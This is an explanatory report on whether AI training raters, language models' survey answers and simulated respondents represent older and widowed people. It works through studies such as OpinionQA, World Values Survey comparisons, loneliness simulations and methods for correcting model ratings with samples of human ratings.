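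Religion also matters. Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. A company that doesn't record raters' religion can't check whether its raters included both groups.

Employment rules can be an obstacle even when a company wants to know. Ouyang and colleagues write that, for legal reasons, they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, so they instead asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Meta's targets and the places reserved for over-50s in the tutoring study show that this obstacle does not apply everywhere.

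### Older experts as trainers

In 2026, however, the Guardian reported a trend of skilled workers over 50 finding jobs as AI trainers. Companies want them for their expertise. A 61-year-old accountant can spot an error in a tax calculation that a 26-year-old generalist would miss, and a former pensions adviser could improve the answers that older users get about survivor's benefits.

Expert raters judge whether an answer is correct, not which answer an older person would prefer. Someone who has spent thirty years reading pension rules may well approve an accurate but dense page that most claimants couldn't understand.

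Professionals who rate models' answers are also online, can use the software and are often well educated, and some are fifteen years below the usual pension age. Hiring more of them would raise the average age of the pool, but a company would learn little about older people who are offline.

Raters' ages may not matter much for some questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people considered each of many everyday scenarios and chose between two courses of action, one of which displayed a particular trait. People chose that action at similar rates whatever their age, gender or nationality.

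This is evidence that a younger pool can sometimes stand in for an older one. But the result is an average over many scenarios, so older and younger people could choose the action equally often overall and still disagree about when it is right. Most participants were in the United States and Britain, and all were people the researchers could recruit as raters.

### When a model does the rating

AI feedback avoids most of these recruitment problems because it needs fewer raters. According to Chalkidis, Meta wrote in its Llama 3 documents that "most of our training data is model-generated". Anthropic began using written principles early, and said that they made Claude 2's values explicit instead of leaving them implicit in raters' choices.

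Using a model to compare answers changes how much any one person can influence the result. If a company collects 100,000 comparisons from people and raises the share from raters over 65 from 1% to 10%, that affects 9,000 comparisons. If a model makes the comparisons instead, a single new principle, such as "prefer answers that a person with little experience of computers could follow", can affect all 100,000. Older people could gain a lot from such a principle, but only if somebody thinks to write it.

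By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had also added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from a study that asked roughly 1,000 American adults what principles an AI system should follow. The principle could take effect without disabled raters having to compare thousands of answers.

Principles can also be too general to help. Anthropic took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which names widowhood and old age among the circumstances in which people have a right to security. That right is little help to a model choosing between two condolence messages. A widowed rater might reject one of them at once for a phrase that nobody writing principles would have thought to rule out.

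Even less is publicly known about the people who write principles than was known about the early raters. Chalkidis concluded that the developers' own staff most likely chose the training aims for all six model families, but found no statement of who chose them in the documents for half of the families.

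## Are models' opinions and values further from those of older and widowed people?

In most published tests, models' answers to survey questions were a little further from those of people over 65 than from those of people under 30. This gap is small compared with the distance between the models and people of any age, and some models hardly show it. The gap for widowed people is about as small, and in the largest study their age could explain it.

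For that study, Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 15 polls that Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. The test has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, family life, privacy, race and trust in science. Pew's records also include the answers of 60 groups of Americans, each defined by a single trait such as age, income, religion or marital status.

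Pew phones panel members without internet access or gives them tablets. The older people in this comparison therefore include some who were offline, which is unusual in research on language models.

### How OpinionQA scores a match

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. As far as the companies disclosed, four were trained only on a pretraining corpus. The other five were also trained on people's sample answers or ratings. The newest, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, dates from late 2022.

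The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option's letter as the next token. They left out the refusal option and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. They could then compare each model's spread of answers with the spread among, say, widowed people.

Most poll options have an order, so some wrong answers are worse than others. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps that people would have to move along the row of options to turn one spread into the other. The representativeness score is

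score = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

where W is the distance and N is the number of options. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Here is an example with four options:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the group's and the model's running totals, with percentages added from left to right. The group's totals are 40, 70 and 90, and the model's are 10, 30 and 60. The gaps are 30, 40 and 30 points, which add up to 100 points, or 1.0 step per person. The score is 1 − 1.0/3, or about 0.67.

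A model that gave every option 25% would do better, with a distance of 0.5 and a score of 0.83. A model that gave 100% to "a great deal", the group's most popular answer, would get only 0.67. So the score penalises a model that gives a single answer where people disagree, and a model can do fairly well by spreading its answers evenly, whatever the question. This may be why ada, a far smaller model than davinci, got the highest score with every age group.

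### Scores by age, marital status and religious attendance

These are the scores for five of the nine models. The first two had only pretraining, and the other three had further training.

| Group | j1-grande | davinci | j1-grande-v2-beta | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 30–49 | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
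| Aged 50–64 | 0.809 | 0.785 | 0.797 | 0.758 | 0.696 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.791 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.698 |
| Never married | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.699 |
| Married | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.761 | 0.698 |
| Widowed | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.752 | 0.694 |
| Never attends services | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.700 |
| Attends more than weekly | 0.807 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.689 |

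The four models trained only on a corpus scored 0.024 to 0.028 lower for people over 65 than for people under 30. More than half of that drop was between the 50–64 group and the over-65 group. OpenAI's models with further training had smaller gaps, from 0.012 for text-davinci-002 down to zero for text-ada-001.

Santurkar and colleagues also name people who often attend religious services as a group that all the models matched poorly. The table only partly supports this. The models trained only on a corpus matched people who attend more than once a week slightly better than people who never attend. Only some of OpenAI's later models show a noticeable gap, and the largest was 0.018.

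The researchers then repeated the test with the answer options in random order. For davinci, the age gap grew slightly, with scores of 0.810 for the youngest group and 0.779 for the oldest. For text-davinci-003, the gap grew from 0.002 to 0.017. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly reliable, but its size depends on details of the test, such as answer order, that are unrelated to anyone's opinions.

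### How much a gap of 0.025 matters

A difference of 0.025 in the score equals 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. On a question with four options, it is equivalent to seven or eight people in every hundred moving to the next option along.

The models are far from everyone's opinions, and the extra distance from older people's is small by comparison. Davinci fell short of a perfect match by 0.230 with people over 65 and by 0.205 with people under 30, so its mismatch with younger people was nearly as large. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

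Davinci matched seven of the 60 groups less closely than it matched older people, including atheists (with a score of 0.759), people who called themselves very liberal (0.768) and Republicans (0.769). In text-davinci-003, political differences were far larger than the age gap, with scores of 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people.

An average over 1,498 questions could hide larger gaps on particular subjects. If older and younger people answer most questions alike but disagree sharply about religion and technology, a model could be close to both groups on most subjects but far from older people on those two. The researchers broke their results down by subject for political ideology, education and income, but not for age.

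A closer match is not always an improvement. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model reproducing a group's opinions perfectly would also reproduce the group's prejudices.

### Values in other countries

*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) looked specifically at age and included countries beyond the United States. It used the World Values Survey, which surveyed about 94,000 people on subjects such as religion, trust, security and politics. Six models answered 249 of the survey's questions: ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version), a related OpenAI model, and four open models.

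Models often change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes, so the researchers asked each question in eight ways and averaged the results. Answers were inconsistent across the eight versions for 56% of the questions, but on nearly all questions, most answers fell on the same option or the ones next to it.

The researchers sorted the questions into 13 categories. For each category, they collected the model's answers and the average answers of six age groups in each of 62 countries. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many related numbers into a few, to turn each set of answers into a point with three coordinates. They then measured the straight-line distance from the model's point to the point for each age group in each country.

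Next they ranked the age groups from nearest to the model (1) to furthest from it (6) and fitted a straight line to the ranks. If the ranks run from 1 to 6 in order from the youngest group to the oldest, the slope is 1. If they run 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5, it is about 0.89. A negative slope means the model is closer to older people.

In the United States, the models leaned towards the values of younger people in most categories, but not on happiness and well-being. The results for China were similar. In Ethiopia and Nigeria the lean was less clear, and Liu and colleagues left explaining this to later work.

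They also tested whether each slope differed from zero, using a 10% significance threshold rather than the usual 5%. Of the 78 combinations of model and category, 46 passed, compared with about eight expected by chance. Each line was fitted to only six points. ChatGPT's slope passed the test in six of the 13 categories.

Ranking also discards the size of the differences. Distances of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04 and 5.05 give the same slope, 1, as distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues reply that people of different ages in these countries do give significantly different answers. Those differences make the ranking meaningful, but they don't show that a model is much further from old people than from young people. On some questions the models were far from every age group.

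In both studies, models lean towards younger people, but only OpinionQA gives an idea of how far. If the lean is about as slight elsewhere, an older user might never notice it.

### Newer models

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, applied the OpinionQA score to models from 2024. They asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option, which is easier with a commercial chatbot than reading off probabilities. Because the method differs, their scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

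| Model | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over | Never married | Widowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 (second version) | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.901 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.897 | 0.879 | 0.899 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| Mistral Large | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.665 | 0.615 |
| Average | 0.851 | 0.827 | 0.851 | 0.816 |

The average age gap, 0.024, is almost the same as davinci's, but it comes mostly from the two models with the lowest scores, OLMo and Mistral Large. Claude and Llama were nearly as close to people over 65 as to people under 30.

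These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Kambhatla and colleagues chose 38 of the OpinionQA questions and used most of them to train a method for correcting the models' answers, which left only four to six for scoring each group. A single question on which older people hold unusual views could produce the whole gap.

The same researchers also used two international surveys, with mixed results. On the World Values Survey, the average score was 0.755 for people aged 16 to 24 and 0.731 for people over 65, which again favours the young. On a survey about science and health, the average was slightly higher for people over 50 than for people under 30. Claude was a clear exception, scoring 0.952 for the younger group and 0.886 for the older one.

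The age gap may therefore have persisted into 2024 in some models and almost disappeared in others, at least on American opinion polls. Companies have released several generations of models since then, so none of these scores applies to the chatbots people are using at the end of 2026.

### Telling a model whose opinions to give

If a model's usual answers are closer to those of younger people, an obvious remedy is to tell it in the prompt to answer as a member of a named group, which is called steering. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups and 500 questions on which Americans often disagree. Their prompts identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

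For each question they kept whichever of the three worked best, which makes steering look somewhat more effective than it would be in practice. Even so, the improvement was modest. Most models moved closer to every group by a similar amount, so the groups that had matched badly before steering still matched worse than the others.

None of the 22 groups was defined by age, marital status or religious attendance, so the experiment can't show whether steering would help with older or widowed people. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) also notes that none was defined by age.

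Liu and colleagues tested age by adding a sentence to the prompt that told ChatGPT to suppose it came from a given country and was between two given ages. They compared its answers with those of Americans in that age group and saw no improvement in eight of the 13 categories.

In one case the added sentence worked well. When ChatGPT was told that it was older, it reported listening to radio news more often, as older Americans do. But Liu and colleagues warn against applying such group patterns to individual users. Older people use social media for news less than younger people do, but many still use it, and a chatbot that assumed an older user didn't would be stereotyping them.

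Newer tests are not much more encouraging. Kambhatla and colleagues found that naming a group did not reliably bring a model closer to it. *SIMBENCH* (2025), by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, compared how well leading models predicted the answers of a whole population with how well they predicted those of a named group within it. A model scores 0 if it does no better than giving every option an equal share, and 100 if its predictions are perfect.

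Naming an age group lowered the score by 1.5 points and naming a marital status lowered it by 1.8, compared with 9.9 for naming a level of religiousness. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so these drops are probably close to the worst case. But they are averages over all ages and all marital statuses, so the drop could be larger for people who are old or widowed.

### Did young raters cause the gap?

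Santurkar and colleagues guessed that very religious, older and widowed people are hard to recruit as raters. If young raters were the main cause of the age gap, the gap should be small in models that have only been pretrained and grow with training on human feedback.

The table below compares davinci, which was trained only on a text corpus, with text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback. Each figure is the first group's score minus the second group's, so a positive figure means the model was closer to the first group.

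| Comparison | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 minus 65 and over | +0.025 | +0.002 |
| Never married minus widowed | +0.018 | +0.005 |
| Never attends services minus attends more than weekly | −0.002 | +0.011 |
| Postgraduate minus less than high school | −0.026 | +0.032 |
| Income of $100,000 or more minus under $30,000 | −0.024 | +0.016 |
| Liberal minus conservative | +0.001 | +0.038 |

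For education, income and politics, the change is what one would expect if training had moved the model toward its raters' views. Davinci was closer to people with little schooling and low incomes, while text-davinci-003 was closer to people with postgraduate degrees and high incomes, and much closer to liberals. OpenAI's early raters were mostly young and well educated. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but add that OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models.

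The age gap nearly disappeared after human feedback because the score for people under 30 fell further, from 0.795 to 0.700, than the score for people over 65, which fell from 0.770 to 0.698. Text-davinci-003, the model trained with feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so it matched neither group's spread of answers well.

OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of further training. AI21 Labs' two versions of j1-grande are a closer pair, and there the age gap rose slightly with further training, from 0.024 to 0.029. Both pairs already had the gap before further training, when raters hadn't yet rated any answers. Young raters therefore can't be the main reason for it, though they may have added a little to it in some models.

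Another possible explanation is the training text. If older people post a third as much as younger ones, a model that imitates web text will imitate them less. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using versions of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, that each had extra training on Reddit posts by one group.

The extra training brought the model's answers closer to those of every group, including "old people". But older people were still among the groups it matched less well, and Williams and colleagues suggest this may be because older people wrote too little of the Reddit text. The "old people" forum counts anyone born in or before 1980 as old, so many of its writers may have been in their forties and fifties.

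Another possible explanation is that a model that spreads its answers fairly evenly will match any group that does the same. Suppose 70% of older people choose the first of four options, 20% the second and 5% each of the others, while younger people divide 40/30/20/10. A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.65 with the older group and 0.83 with the younger one, without having learned anything about either. If older Americans agree with one another more than younger ones do, part of the gap in the early models could have arisen this way. Comparing each group's score with a random guesser's score would show how much of the gap this explains.

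The date of the opinions may also matter. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched the most recent wave of survey answers better than earlier waves, and suggested that present-day raters may be one reason. Another could be recent web text, which is more plentiful than older text. If some older people hold views that were more common thirty years ago, a model that reflects current opinion could be further from their views, whoever wrote its training text or rated its answers.

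Scoring the same model by age group after each stage of its training could separate these causes. The developers of OLMo 2 have released versions from several stages, and Kambhatla and colleagues compared four of them. The overall score on OpinionQA fell from 0.821 for the version trained only on a corpus to 0.654 for the finished one. They did not publish this comparison by age.

### Widowhood or age?

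Widowed people are mostly old and mostly women, and in the United States older women are more religious than average. Any of these traits could explain a poor match between widowed people's opinions and a model's. OpinionQA's published results group people by one trait at a time, so no table compares widowed people with married people of the same age, sex and religion.

A rough calculation shows how much age alone could explain. Suppose that 75% of widowed Americans are over 65, 20% are between 50 and 64, and 5% are between 30 and 49, and that they answer exactly like other people of their age. Averaging davinci's scores for those age groups gives

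0.75 × 0.770 + 0.20 × 0.785 + 0.05 × 0.791 = 0.774

Davinci's actual score with widowed people was 0.777. A slightly higher score is to be expected, because combining groups tends to even out their differences from a model. The other three models trained only on a corpus give the same result to within 0.004. There is therefore no sign in these models that widowhood makes any difference beyond age.

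The results for newer models are less consistent. For Claude 3.5, the same calculation gives 0.922, but the actual score with widowed people was 0.901. Sex is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since Claude matched women slightly better than men. Religion might explain it, or the fact that widowed people tend to be older than the average person over 65. It could also be chance, since each score is based on only four to six questions. On the World Values Survey, the newer models' average score was higher with widowed people (0.745) than with people over 65 (0.731).

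Most polls have too few widowed respondents to separate the effect of widowhood from that of age. The smallest of the 15 Pew polls had about 2,500 respondents. If 6% were widowed, that would be 150 people, perhaps 40 of them women between 65 and 74. With 40 people, the margin of error on a single answer is about 15 percentage points either way, while the gaps being measured are 2 or 3 points. Averaging over many questions would help, but the same few people answer all the questions in a poll, so their peculiarities would not fully cancel out.

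Hu and colleagues had the same difficulty. They also wanted to test combinations of traits, such as women aged 30 to 49, but decided against it because the groups were too small, even in surveys with many thousands of respondents.

Widowhood may also matter more for some questions than for others. The death of a husband could well change a woman's view of how much the state should do for people living alone, or her answer to a poll question about whether she is happy, but it probably wouldn't change her view of driverless cars. An average over all topics would hide such differences, if they exist.

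### From polls to conversations

People seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice poll questions; they ask whether to sell the house, how to word a letter to the bank, or what to say to a friend whose wife has died. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether the opinions they measured would appear in such ordinary use, though they cite early studies that found a liberal lean in other settings too. Williams and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions may also miss mismatches that appear when a model writes freely.

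Models' answers in conversation will probably differ from their answers in OpinionQA. Developers train chatbots not to take sides on contentious subjects, but some of OpenAI's models in OpinionQA declined to answer only about 2% of the time, because the multiple-choice format pushed them to choose a letter. Asked the same question in conversation, a chatbot might set out several views and pick none. An older user would then have no opinion to disagree with, but the reply might still leave out the consideration that mattered most to her.

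Liu and colleagues suggest that a gap in values could affect older users in other ways. A chatbot might show less understanding of traditional beliefs, or wrongly assume that the user is enthusiastic about technology. They present these as possible harms that need further study, and their experiment included no conversations with older people.

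## Can a model stand in for people who were not asked?

When a group is hard to recruit, a company can use a model to answer in the group's place. A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer a survey or rate text as if it were a person with given traits, such as a 78-year-old widow in rural France. The company could simulate 500 such respondents within a day, without having to help any of them use the rating page.

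Surveys of real people take longer and cost far more than simulated ones. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

Interest in using models to stand in for people grew in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues showed that a model given the traits of Americans could reproduce some overall patterns in political surveys. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites later evidence that simulated answers can misrepresent groups within a population.

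*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, by the survey company Verasight, compared the answers of 2,000 American adults with answers that a model generated from the same people's traits. Pollsters and market researchers submitted the questions in December 2025. The generated answers did not match the real ones on either political or non-political questions. Verasight benefits from this result because it sells surveys of real people, but university researchers have reached similar results. Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

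### What the model has to go on

Using a model to stand in for groups missing from its data is circular. A company simulates older people because too few real ones wrote text or rated answers, but the model learned from that same text and those same ratings. This is a little like asking people who use a bank's app what customers without the app want. Some have parents who don't use it and could make a decent guess, but their answers would reflect their own view of their parents.

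A model can learn about a group whose members are missing from web text, because it also learns from text about them, including published survey results. For example, it may have learned from a government table of loneliness by age even if no lonely 80-year-old ever posted anything online. It could then be good at reporting survey findings but bad at imitating an 80-year-old.

Simulated answers are also hard to check. The only way to find out whether simulated widows answer like real ones is to ask real widows. Researchers can make that comparison where a good survey already exists, but that is also where they need a simulation least.

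### Loneliness in four countries

Loneliness is one subject with a good survey. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (October 2026) uses a European Union survey from late 2022 to compare people aged 18 to 34 with people over 65 in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden.

Three of the survey's questions ask how often people feel they lack companionship, feel left out, or feel isolated from others. "Hardly ever or never" scores 1, "some of the time" scores 2 and "often" scores 3, so the total runs from 3 to 9. The younger group was lonelier in all four countries, by 0.89 to 1.30 points.

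The researchers tested Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the role-play version, a model answered the three questions as one adult in a given country and age group. In the estimate version, it estimated the proportion of that age group that would get each score from 3 to 9. The researchers also ran the role-play without mentioning age. Three models, four countries, three wordings and five versions of the task made 180 combinations. They ran each one 50 times, for a total of 9,000 draws.

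The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's. A negative figure means that the younger group was lonelier.

| Country | Real people | Mistral, role-play | Mistral, estimate | Terra, role-play | Terra, estimate | DeepSeek, role-play | DeepSeek, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.37 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | +0.05 | +0.65 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.31 |
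| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | −0.14 | +0.39 | −0.59 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.23 |

With all three wordings of the role-play prompt, Mistral scored older people as lonelier than younger people in France, Italy and Poland, and Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Both models overstated older people's loneliness in every country, by about 0.6 to 2.0 points, while their scores for younger people were within about half a point of the real ones.

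Mistral's simulated older people averaged about 6 in France and Italy, where real older people averaged about 4. Someone who answers "some of the time" to all three questions scores 6. The result fits the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, although the researchers note that their design can't show whether a stereotype caused it.

DeepSeek got the direction of the age difference right everywhere, partly through luck. In France it put both age groups about 0.7 points too low, and the errors nearly cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one score from the other. A charity would have done well using DeepSeek to compare age groups, but it would have planned for too few older people if it had used DeepSeek to estimate how many needed a visitor.

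Telling a model the person's age did not reliably help. It made Mistral's averages less accurate in all four countries and DeepSeek's more accurate in all four, while Terra's results were mixed. Guessing the same score for both age groups, anywhere between their real averages, would give an average error of half the gap between them. Role-play with a stated age was more accurate than that guess in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country, while estimates were more accurate in 11.

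The role-play results also depended on details that should not matter. In Sweden, Terra's gap ranged from −1.70 to +0.90 depending on the prompt's opening sentence. In a small side test in France, reversing the order of the answer options changed the gap from +0.50 to −1.67.

### Why asking for the whole spread often worked better

In every country, Mistral's and Terra's estimates came closer to the real age gap than their role-play did. DeepSeek's estimates were less accurate than its role-play on the age gap but more accurate on the two groups' averages.

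A likely reason is that role-play produces the same imagined person over and over. Suppose seven out of ten older people are hardly ever lonely and score 3, two score 5 and one scores 9. Their average is 4. A model asked to play an older person may produce someone who is lonely some of the time and scores 6, with little change across all 50 attempts. If it is asked what proportion of older people get each score, it has to estimate how many are hardly ever lonely, and it may have learned something about that from published surveys.

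The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the two versions also asked for answers in different formats. But Meister and colleagues had found something similar in 2025. Models that stated a spread of opinions directly came closer to the real spread than models that produced 30 answers in a row.

The survey took place in 2022, so its results may have been in the models' training data, and a good estimate could be partly recall. Recall would be little help with a question that nobody has yet asked older people. An estimate also gives only group totals, so it can't show which older people are lonely or how they would describe their loneliness.

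### Which human sample counts as right

The survey used two samples, which gave different estimates of the age gap. The survey team drew the main sample at random by phone number or, in Sweden, by address. Most people in it answered online, and interviewers phoned those who were digitally excluded. The other sample came from online consumer panels that people had chosen to join.

| Country | Gap in the random sample | Gap in the online panels |
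|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | −0.52 |
| Italy | −0.89 | −1.35 |
| Poland | −1.10 | −0.84 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | −1.79 |

In France, the gap was about half as large in the online panel, mainly because older people in that panel were lonelier. They averaged 4.39, compared with 4.06 in the sample that included phone interviews. One might have expected offline people to be lonelier.

The difference may arise because people admit to less loneliness when speaking to an interviewer by phone than when filling in a form alone. It could also be due to chance, since each French age group had only about 200 to 270 people and the margins of error of the two gaps overlap. In Italy and Sweden, the online panel showed the larger gap because its younger members were lonelier, so leaving out offline people does not shift the result in the same direction in every country.

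The choice of sample can change which method looks better. Against the French random sample, Terra's estimate was off by 0.04 and its role-play by 0.76. Against the online panel, the estimate was off by 0.43 and the role-play by 0.29. If the random sample is closer to the truth, a researcher who had only the online panel would have picked the wrong method.

### Telling a model whose ratings to give

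Companies also use models to rate text, so a developer with no older raters could tell a model to judge a comment as a 65-year-old would. This kind of steering had only modest effects on models' poll answers, and it has not worked much better for ratings.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on three tasks, which were rating how polite an email was, how intimate a tweet was and how offensive a Reddit comment was. It compared each model's spread of ratings with that of a group of real raters, with and without the group's traits in the prompt, using the same kind of score as OpinionQA.

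Naming a group helped ten of the 11 models that had only pretraining. The other 12 had also been trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, and naming a group helped five of them, hurt five and made no difference to two.

The average effect on those 12 models was close to zero, but some groups gained and others lost. The models' ratings moved closer to those of white raters and men, and further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where the score for Black raters fell by 0.074. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet models told to answer as a woman rated the comments as more offensive.

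For the models with further training, naming an age made no clear difference in any age bracket. The oldest bracket was 60 to 69, because Occhipinti and colleagues had dropped the brackets for people in their seventies and eighties, which had only one rater each. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model could rate as an 80-year-old would.

When the prompt named no group, the models with only pretraining were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most of those with further training were closest to the youngest. This could be because young raters influenced the later training, but the pattern varied from task to task, and the early models tested in OpinionQA did not show it for opinions.

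### Adding more traits

Describing a rater to a model in more detail does not necessarily bring its answers closer to those of human raters. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the traits recorded in five data sets, using five fairly small open models. Agreement with the human raters was usually best with one to three traits or none, and never best with the full set.

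These results are for rating how toxic a comment is, in a data set that recorded eight traits. A score of 0 means the model and the rater agreed no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

| Model | No traits | Age only | Best combination | All eight traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.271 | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.226 | 0.299 | 0.258 |
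| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.294 | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.100 | 0.057 | None beat 0.100 | 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.271 |

Eight traits allow 255 combinations, so the best one will look good partly by chance. Traits such as how important religion was to the rater appeared in the best combinations more often than age did. Age on its own lowered agreement in all five models, though for Gemma and Qwen the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

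In one of the five data sets, all the raters were 50 or older and nearly half were retired. They judged whether sentences that called people "old" or "young" were positive or negative. Adding traits brought modest gains in three models and none in the other two.

Naming an age produced one large gain, raising Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points when it identified the emotion in people's accounts of events in their lives. The people in that data set were between 18 and 35.

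### Simulated savers and simulated citizens

Some researchers have given models much more information about each person than a few traits. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. They built one set of simulated people from seven traits, including age, income and marital status, and another from the same traits plus about 175 answers that each real person had given in a long survey on health and ageing. Several of the researchers work for AXA, an insurer with an interest in how people save for retirement.

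The simulated people built from traits alone gave answers that clustered around the average. They also got more questions about money right than real people did and rarely answered "don't know". This would mislead a pension provider, which most needs to hear about the customers who can't follow its letters.

Adding the 175 answers made the simulated people more varied and realistic, although they still knew too much. But those answers came from long interviews with the people being simulated. The method can shorten a survey by predicting how someone who has already answered many questions would answer one more, but it can't replace people whom nobody has interviewed.

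*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could represent a whole public. The study had 640 simulated South Koreans choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, then compared the results with national surveys. The six models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, missed the survey percentages by an average of 23 to 31 points.

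GPT-6 Sol also got the differences between groups wrong about as often as right. In 110 comparisons between two groups, it matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. For example, 53% of real people over 60 preferred stronger penalties to voluntary efforts to protect the environment, slightly more than the 49% of people in their twenties. Simulated people over 60 were the least likely of any simulated age group to prefer penalties, at 32%.

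Simulated people within a group were also too alike. The researchers gave them some of the original survey questions, which asked for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Adding a written life story to the basic traits did not bring the overall percentages closer to the survey results.

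Jang and colleagues then simulated a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that discussed whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 simulated people on records of real respondents. After the discussions, 59% of the real panelists who had decided wanted to resume construction. With each of the six models, the simulated panel ended with a majority for stopping.

In the debates on the eight policy questions, simulated people often changed their minds, but they did so about as much when they could not see what anyone else had said. The debates still looked convincing, since the simulated people gave reasons and replied to one another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists ways in which researchers have checked simulated answers. These debates would probably have passed one of those checks, which is to read the explanations and judge whether they seem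 plausible.

### Correcting a model with some human ratings

Another approach accepts that the model's ratings are wrong and measures by how much. Suppose a company has 1,000 comments and wants to know what share of them older people would find offensive. A model rates all 1,000 and calls 60% offensive. Older people then rate 50 of them, chosen at random, and call 30% offensive, while the model had called 55% of the same 50 offensive. The model was 25 points too high on those, so the company subtracts 25 from 60 and gets 35%:

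corrected share = model's share for all comments + (people's share − model's share, for the comments that people rated)

The human ratings alone would have given 30%. The model's ratings add 5 points because they suggest that the full set is slightly more offensive than the 50 that people happened to see. A refined version of the formula gives the model's ratings less weight where they predict people's ratings poorly.

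Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, added a way to choose whom to ask. They start with a random sample of human ratings. A program then learns from the raters' traits for which groups the model's errors are largest, and the researchers collect more of the remaining ratings from those groups. They weight the results so that the extra ratings don't distort the totals.

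They tried this on 1,000 ratings of politeness and 1,000 of offensiveness, using at most 200 human ratings for each task. GPT-5.2 was least accurate for people over 50. The table shows the average error for that group, in percentage points.

| Method | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 11.5 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with examples of human ratings | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.2 told the rater's traits | 12.9 | 28.4 |
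| Corrected, with people chosen at random | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, with more people where the model errs most | 11.2 | 5.2 |

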